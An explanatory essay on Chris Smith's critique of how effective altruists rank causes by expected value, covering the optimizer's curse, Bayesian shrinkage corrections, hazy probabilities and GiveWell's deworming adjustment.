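# Chris Smith's "The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions" and how effective altruists rank causes

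## What Smith argued and the practice he criticised

Members of the effective altruism movement try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, and use evidence and calculation to decide where both should go. Many of them choose among causes in roughly the same way, by estimating the expected value of each funding opportunity and funding the one that ranks highest. Expected value is the average of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. A project with a 1 in 10 chance of saving 1,000 lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as a project certain to save 100. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, Chris Smith (2019) argued that people who choose this way should expect the top-ranked option to do less good than they estimated, and that the usual remedy often cannot work.

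GiveWell, a research organisation that recommends charities and grants, mostly in global health, is the clearest example of the practice. GiveWell's *How we work, #1* (2023) describes a donor choosing between a programme that saves a life for $50,000 and one that saves a life for $5,000, which is roughly GiveWell's estimate for its top charities. Such estimates affect where money goes. GiveWell ranked malaria nets and deworming treatments above GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, as a direct result of its calculations, even though it considered GiveDirectly the strongest organisation it had ever seen.

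Large funders still follow the practice Smith criticised. In November 2025 GiveWell (2025) still called cost-effectiveness analyses the most important single input into its grant recommendations. Its bar for funding a programme was then eight times the good that the same money would do as extra spending by people in poverty. It called its numbers "extremely rough" and warned readers not to take them literally. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, also compares grants by estimated cost-effectiveness. In 2025 it compared its own estimates for a set of GiveWell's grants with GiveWell's, and its estimates were on average 1.11 times as high. The two sets of models agreed closely, but the comparison didn't test either against actual results.

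Smith spent about two and a half years as a research analyst at GiveWell, and for most of that time he was the point person on its main cost-effectiveness analyses. He published the essay on his blog on 3 April 2019 and linked it the next day on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The forum's topic page *Optimizer's curse* lists it with 61 comments. He told readers there that he was still a "huge fan" of GiveWell, and he thought the problem was worse in other parts of the movement.

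### Why the top of the list disappoints

Any estimate of a project's value contains some error. Estimates are called unbiased if those errors average out to zero over many estimates. Suppose a funder has unbiased estimates for a hundred projects and picks the project with the highest one. That project may be very good, or it may be only fairly good, with an estimate that happened to be too high. In a long list, the highest estimate is usually at least somewhat too high. The decision analysts James E. Smith (not Chris Smith) and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. The option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when each estimate taken alone is unbiased.

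The gap widens as the estimates become less certain, which is why Smith thought effective altruists were very vulnerable to this problem. They have looked at a great many causes and are often hugely uncertain about the ones they favour. A commenter on the forum objected that people who reason with probabilities don't particularly tend to overestimate. Smith agreed, but he was worried about choosing the best-looking options from many fair estimates, because those few are likely to include the overestimates.

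The optimizer's curse also affects funders who avoid spreadsheets. Smith imagines someone who thinks that an issue seems awfully big, that a certain group would cost little to fund and has a small chance of solving it, and that the group therefore compares well with the alternatives. This reasoning uses no formula, but it still involves uncertainty, room for bias and a choice of the best-looking option. He added in a footnote that looking at an opportunity from several perspectives may reduce the disappointment. When a reader asked whether this helped, since somebody still has to pick a winner, Smith agreed that such informal thinking "definitely doesn't make the Optimizer's Curse a non-issue". GiveWell has since replied to critics, in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, that it already mostly addresses the curse by adjusting key inputs sceptically.

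### Models outside their range

Smith also criticises how effective altruists use models in general. In his experience they are far more likely than most people to base decisions on abstract models, and he thinks they put too little effort into asking where a model stops applying. He borrows an illustration from the mathematician John D. Cook's *Following an idea to its logical conclusion* (2018). Doubling the length of two parallel sides of a football field doubles its area, but after fifteen doublings a side of 100 metres would be almost 3,300 kilometres long. Each step follows logically from the last, yet the rule fails because the Earth is round and the shape is no longer close to a rectangle. Cook's other example is closer to charity. If the response to a drug rises in a straight line between 10 and 100 milligrams, no sensible person expects the line to continue up to a kilogram, and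 it may well bend before 200 milligrams.

In the football field case, anyone can work out when the formula stops being accurate, because we know the size of the Earth. Nobody has a comparable figure for estimates of a cause's value. The example is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show at what point those estimates become unreliable.

Smith then borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from David Chapman's online book *Meaningness*. In mathematics, to reduce a problem is to swap it for an easier one whose solution leaves little else to do. Someone travelling from rural California to Athens, Georgia, can fly from San Francisco to Atlanta, which leaves only the trips to and from the airports. In *Wrong-way reductions*, Chapman defines a wrong-way reduction as replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder, or even impossible, to solve. His example is a fan who tries to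 predict which team will win by predicting how many goals each will score. Comparing the two scores is trivial, but predicting them is harder than predicting the winner. Chapman lists Bayesianism (the view that rational beliefs are probabilities, revised by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in) and utilitarianism among the cases.

Smith's template for the pattern is that if we had a certain thing, which we usually lack, we could solve every instance of a hard problem with a simple strategy. People who propose such solutions either overlook the missing thing or find a proxy for it. Smith grew up among evangelical Christians, many of whom treated the Bible as a complete and infallible guide to life. The first commandment plainly answers whether to worship the Judeo-Christian God. On abortion, the reader finds a commandment against murder but also passages that call for executions, and must work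 out how alike abortion, murder and execution are. On whether to keep dating someone or start a business, it is hard to know where to begin. Believers with doubts could always take them to a wiser church member, whose explanations would satisfy people inside the community but few outside it.

The comparison with effective altruism is clear but a little unkind. It describes how a community could keep believing in a bad method, which isn't evidence that the method is bad. Chapman's example of the football fan supports Smith better. Someone may be able to judge that one project is more promising than another without being able to say how many lives either will save, and requiring two numbers makes that person's task harder. Whether effective altruists are often in this position depends on the particular causes they compare, and can't be answered from the template alone.

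### Hazy probabilities

The missing thing that interests Smith most is a set of trustworthy probabilities. He holds that probability is a mathematical concept which helps with many kinds of uncertainty and fits some much better than others. To show this he gives six statements, which run as follows:

1. A hypothetical fair coin, tossed fairly, has a 50% chance of landing heads.
2. Two friends in a bar flip a coin to decide who buys the next round, and each has a 50% chance of winning.
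3. Experts see a 20% chance that a gallon of gasoline will cost more than $3.00 in a year's time.
4. One expert thinks there is an 80% chance that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, will hold for another five years.
5. Another sees a 20% chance that people will commonly solve everyday problems with quantum computers by 2100.
6. An atheist puts the chance that an all-powerful god exists at "2%".

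Smith thinks probability becomes less useful as one goes down the list. People have watched many coins land, but nobody has observed many universes and counted the ones with gods. If asked why 2% and not 4% or 0.5%, the atheist probably couldn't explain clearly, and other atheists might answer 10%, 1% or 0.001%. These are all low, but the highest is ten thousand times the lowest, and an expected value calculated by multiplying by the probability would vary by the same factor. Smith calls a probability hazy when it has so little basis that sensible people could differ by orders of magnitude.

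Smith tried to estimate the probability that whole-brain emulation, running a copy of a person's brain as software, would arrive in his lifetime. He first guessed 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. That is the midpoint only if one counts in powers of ten. The ordinary average of his two guesses is about 1 in 200, five times as high, and his knowledge of brains and computers gives him no reason to prefer one way of averaging over the other.

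Smith thinks that effective altruists have, more or less, spent a decade making rough guesses of this sort about many scenarios, combining them with even rougher guesses about how much good they could do in each, and ranking causes by the result. The optimizer's curse applies here because, among many hazy assessments, some will come out high through ignorance or error, and those are the ones that attract attention.

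A reader asked about Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose studies found that some people forecast world events well by breaking questions down and assigning probabilities to the parts. Smith called the work "super exciting" and thought the method succeeds because geopolitical events resemble earlier ones. He doubted that it would do as well on whether humans will leave the solar system by 2100. He pictured a spectrum, rather than a sharp line, between risks that people can quantify and uncertainty that they cannot, a distinction that economists call Knightian after Frank Knight.

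### Must uncertainty become a number?

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, had written that it hardly matters which uncertainty one calls Knightian, because "you still have to cash out all your uncertainty into a credence". A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability. Soares reasoned that every choice is a kind of bet, including the choice to wait and find out more. In his view, people who expect surprises can widen their error bars, leave room for possibilities they have not thought of, and expect their credence to change a good deal, but they still have to act on the best number they have.

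Smith cites this passage as a wrong-way reduction. "I don't have to use probabilistic decision theory to decide how to act," he writes, and later, "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." He allows that treating unknown possibilities as equally likely sometimes works. If a friend is at a coffee shop one block away and you forgot to ask in which direction, a 50–50 guess will get you there after one block or three. But if a charity plans to hand out a vitamin at three times the dose that researchers tested, he thinks it would be better to talk to people who understand vitamins than to assume even odds that the benefit rises faster or slower than the dose.

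Soares could reply that deciding to consult an expert is also a bet. The disagreement then depends on whether a person has to maximise expected value. A credence is hard to avoid if they do, but otherwise they could use other rules. A commenter on Smith's forum thread pointed to one: keep a set of probabilities and choose the action whose expected result is best under the least favourable of them. Smith proposes no such rule himself. As evidence that people can manage without formal Bayesian calculation, he cites venture capitalists, who fund things they are extremely uncertain about. He reasons that smart investors with so much money at stake would use such calculation if it improved returns, and as far as he can tell they rarely do. A commenter who had interned at a small venture capital firm answered that such investors use numerical estimates all the time, though cruder ones than effective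 altruists use. Neither had data on which investors did better. The disagreement has since come up in discussions of AI risk, where Richard Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, blames many miscommunications on different norms for discussing how likely unprecedented events are.

The best reply to Smith on hazy numbers came from the same commenter, whom Smith addresses as Kyle, a name he also gave his atheist. The commenter wrote that the atheist's 2% has a definite meaning: a willingness to bet on the god's existence at odds of at most 50 to 1. A Bayesian also treats it differently from the probability of a coin toss, because the two differ in robustness, or how readily new evidence should shift them. One can quantify robustness by imagining a week of research on the question and writing down how likely each possible credence would be at the end.

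Smith thought the betting interpretation was usually reasonable, but he feared that people go from thinking "I would bet at 50 to 1" to thinking "this is as likely as a fair fifty-sided die coming up 17". He said robustness "points in the right direction", but thought it was difficult and perhaps impossible to quantify reliably in the cases that worried him.

Kyle does show that a hazy probability means something, but this doesn't settle what a funder should do with it. A plain expected-value calculation treats a 2% probability the same way whether it rests on a thousand trials or on a hunch, so robustness has to be accounted for in another step. The Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse does this by giving less weight to shakier estimates. But it requires a measure of how shaky each estimate is, and Smith doubts anyone can supply one.

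### Three claims

Smith conceded in the thread that he may have made the post too broad, and some of the quarrelling under it came from readers who were defending or attacking different things. The essay makes three main claims:

- The estimates at the top of a ranking run too high.
- The Bayesian repair is often unavailable.
- People should not try to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities.

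One can accept the claim about high estimates and reject the rest of Smith's argument. Luke Muehlhauser, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, had written about the curse in 2011 and called its solution, combining each estimate with a prior, "rather straightforward". A prior is the probability distribution one holds for an option's true value before seeing the estimate. Smith agrees that this may work very well for an organisation with a long record of both estimates and measured results, but he objects that most philanthropy has no such record. A reader could share that objection and still think that rough probabilities are better than none. Smith told Kyle that Bayesian methods are "correct in a technical sense", and that he was concerned about how seldom people can quantify what the methods require.

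The case against precise probabilities hardly depends on the curse. Kyle imagined a group that picks projects at random and tries only to estimate each one accurately. Because the group does not choose projects for their high estimates, the curse does not affect it, yet it would still want to learn more and try several models. Kyle concluded that most of Smith's recommendations were general good sense with no special connection to the curse. Smith answered that trying several models takes time and money, and is more worthwhile where the curse is likely to do serious damage.

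Under the heading "Doing better", Smith recommends distrusting models outside the domains where people have tested them, preferring opportunities that look good under several models, and funding some work whose results show up soon enough to test the models. He also recommends learning more about the subject, preparing society for problems that nobody can foresee, and admitting that no reliable universal formula exists. People he had discussed the essay's ideas with wanted an explicit adjustment that would make the usual rankings valid again, but he wrote that he had none to offer.

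## How large the overestimate is and how the Bayesian correction works

The claim that estimates at the top of a ranking run too high is a theorem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved it for anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Suppose there are n options with true values μ₁, …, μₙ, and an analyst produces the estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. A true value here means the expected value that the analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, so it leaves out the luck that later makes a project go well or badly. The estimates are unbiased, so each Vᵢ equals μᵢ on average. Now write V* and μ* for the estimate and the true value of whichever option has the highest estimate. The theorem is

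E[V* − μ*] ≥ 0,

where E stands for the average. The quantity on the left is the expected disappointment.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to an overestimate even when each estimate is right on average. In a simple example, two projects would each save 100 lives, and a study of either one is equally likely to estimate 90 or 110. A funder who commissions both studies and backs the project with the higher estimate will see at least one 110 three times out of four. The higher estimate therefore averages 105, while the project still saves 100 lives.

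Ben-Haim (2019) proves the general result in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let V* and μ* be the estimate and true value of the chosen option, and V_b and μ_b those of the truly best option. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so V* is at least V_b. No option is worth more than the best one, so μ* is at most μ_b. Therefore V* − μ* ≥ V_b − μ_b. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and don't determine which option is truly best. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero, and exactly zero only if the estimates always lead to the best option.

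Analysts of randomised experiments call the same problem the winner's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes several ways to measure it. One is to compare the winner's estimate with the winner's true value, as Smith and Winkler do. Another is to compare that estimate with the true value of the best option on the list. The two measures differ by μ_b − μ*, the best option's true value minus the winner's, which is what a funder loses by backing the wrong project. An inflated estimate for the right project does no harm unless somebody relies on it, for instance to decide whether the project clears a funding bar.

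### The size of the error

Smith and Winkler measure the disappointment in standard deviations of the estimates' errors. The standard deviation measures spread, and in a normal distribution (the bell curve) about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. If three options are all truly worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors, the highest estimate averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero. With a standard deviation of 100 lives, a funder who picks that option should expect to be 85 lives too optimistic.

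The figure is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), give about two for thirty. Disappointment grows slowly with the length of the list, increasing less than two and a half times between three options and thirty. But it doubles if the error in every estimate doubles, so even a short list is a problem for a funder whose estimates are all very uncertain.

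Options with equal true values are the worst case, since even a perfect analysis could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. An error in their original simulation made the disappointment seem to almost vanish once the options differed much. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed the error, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. The table gives some of the corrected values, with gaps and disappointments measured in standard deviations of the estimation error.

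| Gap between neighbouring true values | Disappointment, 2006 figure | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 1.0, the funder picks the best option almost three-quarters of the time but should still expect it to fall short of its estimate by about half a standard deviation, well over twice the figure first printed. The wrong numbers are still in circulation, and Ben-Haim reproduced them in teaching notes twelve years after the correction.

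### Deriving the correction

An unbiased estimate still needs correcting because "unbiased" only means that estimates would average out to a project's true value if analysts studied it many times. A funder has an estimate and wants to infer the true value. Among all the projects that might have produced an estimate of 250 lives, there may be many ordinary ones whose studies happened to come out high and few that really save 250.

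Smith and Winkler's remedy is to state a prior for the true values and a distribution for the errors, combine them with the estimates by Bayes' rule, and rank the options by posterior mean, the expected true value that results. They call this "disciplined skepticism". With normal distributions the calculation is short. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation τ, the true spread. Let the estimate V equal the true value plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the error spread. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible true value μ by the probability of getting V if μ were correct. The product is proportional to

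exp[ −(μ − m)²/2τ² − (V − μ)²/2σ² ].

As a function of μ this is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak, where (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives

posterior mean = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean,

α = 1 / (1 + (error spread / true spread)²).

The shrinkage factor α is 1 when the estimate has no error, and the funder can then use the estimate unchanged. As the error grows, α falls towards 0 and the funder relies more on the prior. When the prior and the error have equal spreads, α is one half. *How much do you believe your results* works through a case like this with a prior mean of zero, where a measured result of 4 implies an expected true value of 2.

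Suppose projects of a certain kind save 0 lives per million dollars on average, and their true values have a spread of 100. A well-tested project and a speculative one both come from this group, but the error in the speculative project's estimate has four times the spread of the error in the well-tested one's. The last row changes one assumption, discussed below.

| Project | True spread | Error spread | α | Estimate | Posterior mean |
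|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested | 100 | 50 | 0.8 | 250 | 200 |
| Speculative | 100 | 200 | 0.2 | 600 | 120 |
| Speculative, from a more varied class | 400 | 200 | 0.8 | 600 | 480 |

For the well-tested project, the ratio of the spreads is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and α is 1/1.25, or 0.8. For the speculative project, the ratio is 2, its square is 4, and α is 1/5, or 0.2. The speculative project had a much higher estimate but ends up with the lower expected value. Its estimate would have had to be 1,000 for the two expected values to be equal.

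The formula uses the spread of the errors, not the spread of the estimates. The estimates vary more because they contain both the errors and the real differences between projects. In the well-tested class, the spread of the estimates is about 112, and a funder who mistakenly used that number would get an α of 0.44 and cut the 250 to about 111.

### What the correction changes and what it leaves alone

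If all the options have the same prior and the same error spread, they also have the same α. Every estimate then moves towards the same mean by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. The funder backs the same project but forecasts a lower value for it. The ranking can change only when the options differ in their priors or in how reliable their estimates are.

A larger error spread doesn't by itself justify a larger discount, because α depends on the ratio between the error spread and the spread of true values. In the last row of the table, the speculative class has errors four times as large as those of the well-tested class, but its true values are also four times as spread out. Its α is therefore also 0.8, and the estimate of 600 becomes 480. People who fund speculative causes can reasonably resist the correction on these grounds. They may agree that their estimates are very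 rough and still hold that the best projects in their field are far better than the best elsewhere. The formula can't be used to check whether they are right, because the spread of true values is one of its inputs.

The solution is as mathematically straightforward as Muehlhauser said. One of his readers objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates with the same problem. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) answers this objection. A posterior mean is the average true value of an option given all the estimates. Because the funder chooses using only those estimates, the choice gives no further information about the true values, and the average disappointment is zero. By the same reasoning, no other rule that uses the same estimates can pick options with a higher average true value than the corrected ranking does.

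Both results assume that the funder's prior matches the actual distribution of true values. Suppose the true values have a spread of 100 but the funder believes it is 200. For the speculative project, α is then 0.5 instead of 0.2. The estimate of 600 shrinks only to 300, which is two and a half times the correct figure of 120. This mistake is likely because people who know little about a field tend to choose wide priors. Another of Muehlhauser's readers liked the argument but did not see which prior to use, and Smith's later objection starts from the same difficulty.

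A funder who can obtain two independent estimates of each option can remove the overestimate without a prior. The funder chooses using one set of estimates and takes the forecast from the other. Because the errors in the second set didn't influence the choice, they average zero for the chosen option. This makes the forecast unbiased, but it doesn't make a noisy option any less likely to be chosen.

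The correction also doesn't make the funder cautious about risk. In the example above, the standard deviation of the true value after the correction is still about 45 lives for the well-tested project and about 89 for the speculative one. A funder who maximises expected value compares only the corrected estimates, 200 and 120. A commenter on the forum version of *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 post on the curse, pointed out that not everyone is comfortable ignoring the remaining uncertainty.

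### Simulated charity rankings

The post's pseudonymous author, titotal, tested the correction in a simulated charity ranking with the same numbers as the example. Each of 30 interventions had a true effect drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, and its estimate added an independent error with a standard deviation of 50. In the median of 10,000 runs, the top estimate was about 50 lives too high, or roughly 25% of the true value. This matches the formula, under which the chosen option is worth on average 0.8 of its estimate. The top-ranked intervention was the best in a narrow majority of runs and usually among the best three in the rest. After the correction, overestimates and underestimates of the top-ranked intervention were equally common.

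The results were much worse when half of the interventions had errors of 200. These 15 speculative interventions were no better on average than the 15 well-tested ones, but their estimates varied far more, so a funder following the naive rule of picking the highest estimate chose one of them 93% of the time. titotal compared the top intervention of each kind and found that the funder had picked the worse of the two in about 70% of runs. Ignoring the speculative interventions would have saved nearly twice as many lives. With the correction, the funder picked a well-tested intervention 90% of the time and made the right choice about 75% of the time. The corrected rule also saved more lives on average than ignoring the speculative interventions, because a speculative estimate was occasionally high enough to justify funding even after an 80% cut.

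These figures show how strongly differences in reliability can distort a ranking. They don't show that speculative causes are worse, because titotal gave both groups the same distribution of true effects. If the speculative effects were four times as spread out, as in the last row of the table, the best-looking speculative intervention would save about four times as many lives on average as the best-looking well-tested one, and the naive rule would usually be right to choose it.

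Other assumptions matter too:

- **Long tails.** In a long-tailed distribution most values lie close together and a few are enormous. If the true effects are like this, the curse weakens, because the best option is often so far ahead that ordinary errors can't lift a rival above it. With very long tails the top estimate can be close to accurate, provided the errors don't grow along with the effects. If it is the errors that have long tails, the curse gets stronger.
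- **Correlated errors.** Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, all based on one estimate of how much oil it holds. A mistake in that estimate tends to push every plan's value in the same direction. In the case of two projects worth 100 lives, perfectly correlated studies would both give 90 or both give 110, and the winning figure would be right on average. A funder who assumes independent errors will therefore correct too much. But errors that malaria programmes share with one another offer little protection when the funder compares malaria with cash transfers.
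- **Pessimistic estimators.** One might hope that cautious analysts cancel the curse. With 30 options, a true spread of 100 and errors of 200, they would have to underrate every option by roughly 350 lives, although the best of the 30 really saves only about 200. Nearly all of their individual estimates would be too low. The ranking would not improve at all, because subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves the order unchanged.

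### When a higher estimate is worse news

The correction so far assumes that the funder knows how reliable each estimate is. If the funder doesn't know, a very high estimate can be a worse sign than a fairly high one. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 how this can happen when performance depends partly on ability and partly on a process that amplifies early luck. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes their model and illustrates it with 8,297 acts in the American music charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45 on average, while acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects. The biggest hits were poorer evidence of talent because they owed so much to word of mouth and early luck.

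The same reversal appears in titotal's mixed population if each project is equally likely to be well-tested or speculative and the funder can't tell which. An estimate of 225 lives then implies an expected true value of about 86, while an estimate of 350 implies only about 80. Well-tested projects almost never get estimates as high as 350, so a project that does is probably speculative. The expected value rises again at still higher estimates, and the reversal disappears if all estimates are equally reliable.

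A commenter in the 2019 forum thread on Smith's essay worried that this applies to comparisons between causes, since the value of AI safety research is much more uncertain than the short-term benefits of cash transfers. The worry is justified for a funder who sees only a list of point estimates. In this example, though, everyone can see which cause is more speculative, so a funder can use that knowledge to discount each estimate by its own α. Within each class, a higher estimate then always means a higher expected value.

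In July 2026, the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed titotal's post in *The optimizer's curse*. He wrote that the curse is "not that the optimizer is making bad decisions" but that a naive estimate of the resulting value is too optimistic. This is correct for the problem he had in mind, in which someone makes the best available choice in each of many situations and then adds up the expected payoffs to value the whole plan. It is also correct for a list of equally reliable options with a common prior. But in titotal's mixed list, the naive rule does make bad decisions, because it ignores what the funder knows about how reliable each estimate is.

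Gelman had worked on the problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in a 2007 paper, independently of Smith and Winkler, and both groups used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In a hierarchical model, the true values of all the options come from a common distribution, and the analyst treats its mean and spread as unknown instead of fixing them in advance. The model shrinks the estimates strongly towards a common mean if they vary little more than their errors alone would explain, and shrinks them less if they vary far more. The analyst still needs to know how large the errors are and which options belong in the same group.

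## Making the correction without a track record

The Bayesian correction requires the average true value of projects of a given kind, the spread of those true values, and the spread of the errors in the estimates. An organisation that has estimated many projects and later measured what they achieved can calculate all three from its records. The measured results give the average and spread of the true values, and the gaps between estimates and results give the spread of the errors. An oil company is roughly in this position, because it eventually drills and finds out how much oil there was.

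Effective altruists seldom have such records, as Smith objected. Nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most philanthropic programmes. Most funders don't write down an expected value before they decide, so there is often no estimate to compare with even a well-measured result. Many causes that interest effective altruists are also too new for anyone to have collected data.

The missing numbers can determine which project gets the money. In the earlier example, the well-tested project was worth 200 lives after correction, while the speculative one was worth 120 or 300, depending on whether the true values of speculative projects had a spread of 100 or 200. The two projects tie at a spread of about 141. Sensible people could easily disagree about whether the true spread is above or below 141, and a funder who has never measured a speculative project has no records to settle it.

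### Substitutes for data

One way to fill the gap is to treat every possibility as equally likely, like the even odds in Smith's vitamin example that the benefit rises faster or slower than the dose. But the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. Someone could divide "slower" into three cases, in which the benefit still rises, levels off or turns into harm. With four equally likely possibilities, the chance of "faster" drops from a half to a quarter without any new evidence about vitamins.

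Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, preferred to rely on intuition. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011), he argued that expected value estimates always need adjusting with a Bayesian prior, but that people can rarely do this sensibly by explicit calculation. He thought his brain drew on many comparable cases to form a prior, and that he would lose accuracy by counting only what he could name and justify. He would rather state the intuition "without pretense that it is anything but an intuition" and let others challenge it.

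Smith agrees that intuitions deserve weight, but he finds this position odd. Anyone who can draw the curve for a prior can apply the formula, even if the prior isn't well justified. If Karnofsky can't do that, Smith suspects that Karnofsky's intuition isn't a probability distribution. He thinks Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking, and that calling it a Bayesian adjustment wrongly suggests there is a general mathematical method for it.

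Smith's inference isn't conclusive. People can recognise a face without being able to draw it, and Karnofsky worried that a formal version of an intuitive adjustment would be worse than the intuition. But the difference between the two matters to a funder, because the proof that the correction removes the average disappointment applies to a calculation from a prior. A funder who marks an estimate down from 600 to 120 on instinct can't rely on that proof, however good the instinct is. Other people also can't tell whether the funder doubted the study or thought that projects of this kind rarely achieve much.

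### Whether any prior will do

Kyle, Smith's main opponent in the 2019 forum thread, thought people could make the correction even without data, because they can always specify a prior. Kyle thought any particular prior was as hard to attack as to defend. Once people have applied Bayes' rule, they should no longer expect their highest estimates to be too high. The corrected estimates may still be wrong in either direction, but Kyle regarded that as ordinary ignorance, which the optimizer's curse doesn't explain.

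Another commenter answered that this only moves the problem to choosing a good prior. Smith and Winkler's proof holds for an absurd prior as well as a sensible one, because it averages over the true values using that same prior. It therefore can't show that the corrected estimates will match later measurements.

The commenter made the case with coins. A version with small numbers shows how badly the correction can fail. Suppose a gambler has 71 coins and wants to pick the one that will land heads most often. The gambler knows from long experience that one of them lands heads 80% of the time. The other 70 are fair, but the gambler doesn't know this and gives each a uniform prior, which treats every long-run frequency of heads from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The gambler flips each of the 70 four times, applies Bayes' rule and picks the coin with the highest posterior mean.

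Under a uniform prior, a coin that lands heads k times in n flips has a posterior mean of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Three heads in four flips give 4/6, or about 67%, which doesn't beat 80%. Four heads give 5/6, or about 83%, which does. A fair coin lands heads four times running with probability 1/16, so the chance that none of the 70 does it is

(15/16)⁷⁰ ≈ 1.1%.

Only in that case does the gambler pick the better coin. A random pick would find it 1 time in 71, or about 1.4%.

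So the Bayesian gambler does slightly worse than chance, and expects 83% heads from a coin that will land heads 50% of the time. With no flips, the gambler would have chosen correctly, because the uniform prior gives every unfamiliar coin a mean of only 50%. Four flips are too few to overcome a bad prior, and with 70 coins, at least one will probably land heads all four times by luck. After 20 flips each, an unfamiliar coin would need at least 17 heads to overtake the known one, and the gambler would choose correctly about 91% of the time.

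Kyle replied that the problem was the prior. He said that anyone who thinks the coins are fair should use a prior of 50%, and that anyone who doesn't know whether they are fair lacks information, which isn't a failing of Bayes' rule. The other commenter answered that people who face hazy probabilities almost always lack information.

Kyle judged success by whether the estimates are unbiased according to the chooser's own beliefs, while the other commenter judged it by whether they match later results. A funder who wants to save lives needs estimates that match later results. But Kyle's position is stronger than the coin case suggests, because leaving the estimates uncorrected is no safer. The raw frequency for a coin with four heads is 100%, so an uncorrected gambler would make the same wrong choice and expect even more from it. In the formula for the shrinkage factor, leaving an estimate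 uncorrected is equivalent to using a prior of unlimited width.

The flips could also have exposed the bad prior. If the prior were right, each number of heads from zero to four would be equally common, and about 14 of the 70 coins would land heads all four times. With fair coins, about four would do so, and about 26 would land heads exactly twice. A gambler who compared all the results would see that they vary no more than chance would explain. A hierarchical model uses this information to pull the estimates for the lucky coins back towards 50%, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests one for people whose priors are too wide.

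That remedy needs many comparable options. Suppose there were only three unfamiliar coins, and they landed heads four times, twice and once. This result is only about 1.4 times as likely under the uniform prior as it is if the coins are fair, so the gambler would learn almost nothing about which assumption was right. A funder who compares a handful of very different causes has a similar problem, and may have to wait decades to see a single result.

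Nobody in the thread settled what to do when several priors look equally reasonable. Kyle would average over them, but the other commenter pointed out that there are several reasonable ways to average, and that a prior over priors raises the same question. Kyle answered that every system of reasoning rests on unproven assumptions, which is true but doesn't help a funder whose ranking changes at a spread of 141. Smith proposed a more useful standard, which is whether people's priors are good enough for explicit calculation to beat "careful skepticism, information gathering, hunches, and critical thinking". He doubted that they are where uncertainty is poorly understood, but no one had results to test this.

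### GiveWell's adjustment for deworming

GiveWell faces this problem in practice and publishes how it handles it. Deworming is the hardest case. Treating children for parasitic worms is cheap, but GiveWell's argument for it rests mainly on follow-ups to a single trial. The follow-ups found that treated children earned 10% more per year as adults. Smith gives several reasons to doubt that today's programmes will do the same. The children in the trial had much heavier infections than is typical now, and the researchers assigned treatment in an unconventional way. None of the health measurements explains such a large rise in income.

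GiveWell multiplies the 10% by 0.13, which leaves a gain of 1.3%. Adam Salisbury, a researcher there, explained in 2023 that nobody had replicated the result and that it looked implausibly large compared with the modest effects on outcomes such as years of schooling. GiveWell cuts the trial results for vitamin A supplements much less, multiplying them by 0.74, and leaves those for seasonal malaria drugs roughly unchanged.

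The 0.13 works like a shrinkage factor with a prior mean of zero. In the normal model, it implies that the errors have about 2.6 times the spread of the true effects. If that ratio were 2, the factor would be 0.20 and the income gain 2%. If it were 3.5, the gain would be about 0.75%. Someone who can't tell these ratios apart is therefore unsure of deworming's main benefit by a factor of more than 2.5. Salisbury admits that GiveWell may be correcting too much or too little and can't find out which, because it never observes the true effect on income, so GiveWell accepts Smith's objection about missing data.

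Salisbury also writes that GiveWell makes these adjustments without specifying a mathematical distribution for the prior. He considers the approach "conceptually similar" to the Bayesian one, and in 2022 GiveWell cited deworming as an analysis where it used a Bayesian approach. Smith would presumably object to calling it Bayesian. The adjustment is still much better than none, since a funder who took the 10% literally would be relying on the kind of surprising result that tends to disappoint.

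A reader of Salisbury's post worried about using a fixed multiplier. If the trial had found a 40% rise in income, multiplying by 0.13 would give 5.2%, even though the finding would be much harder to believe. In the normal model, a higher estimate should raise the expected value. But a higher estimate can lower it if the funder is unsure how reliable the study is, and the oddities of the deworming trial give GiveWell reason to be unsure.

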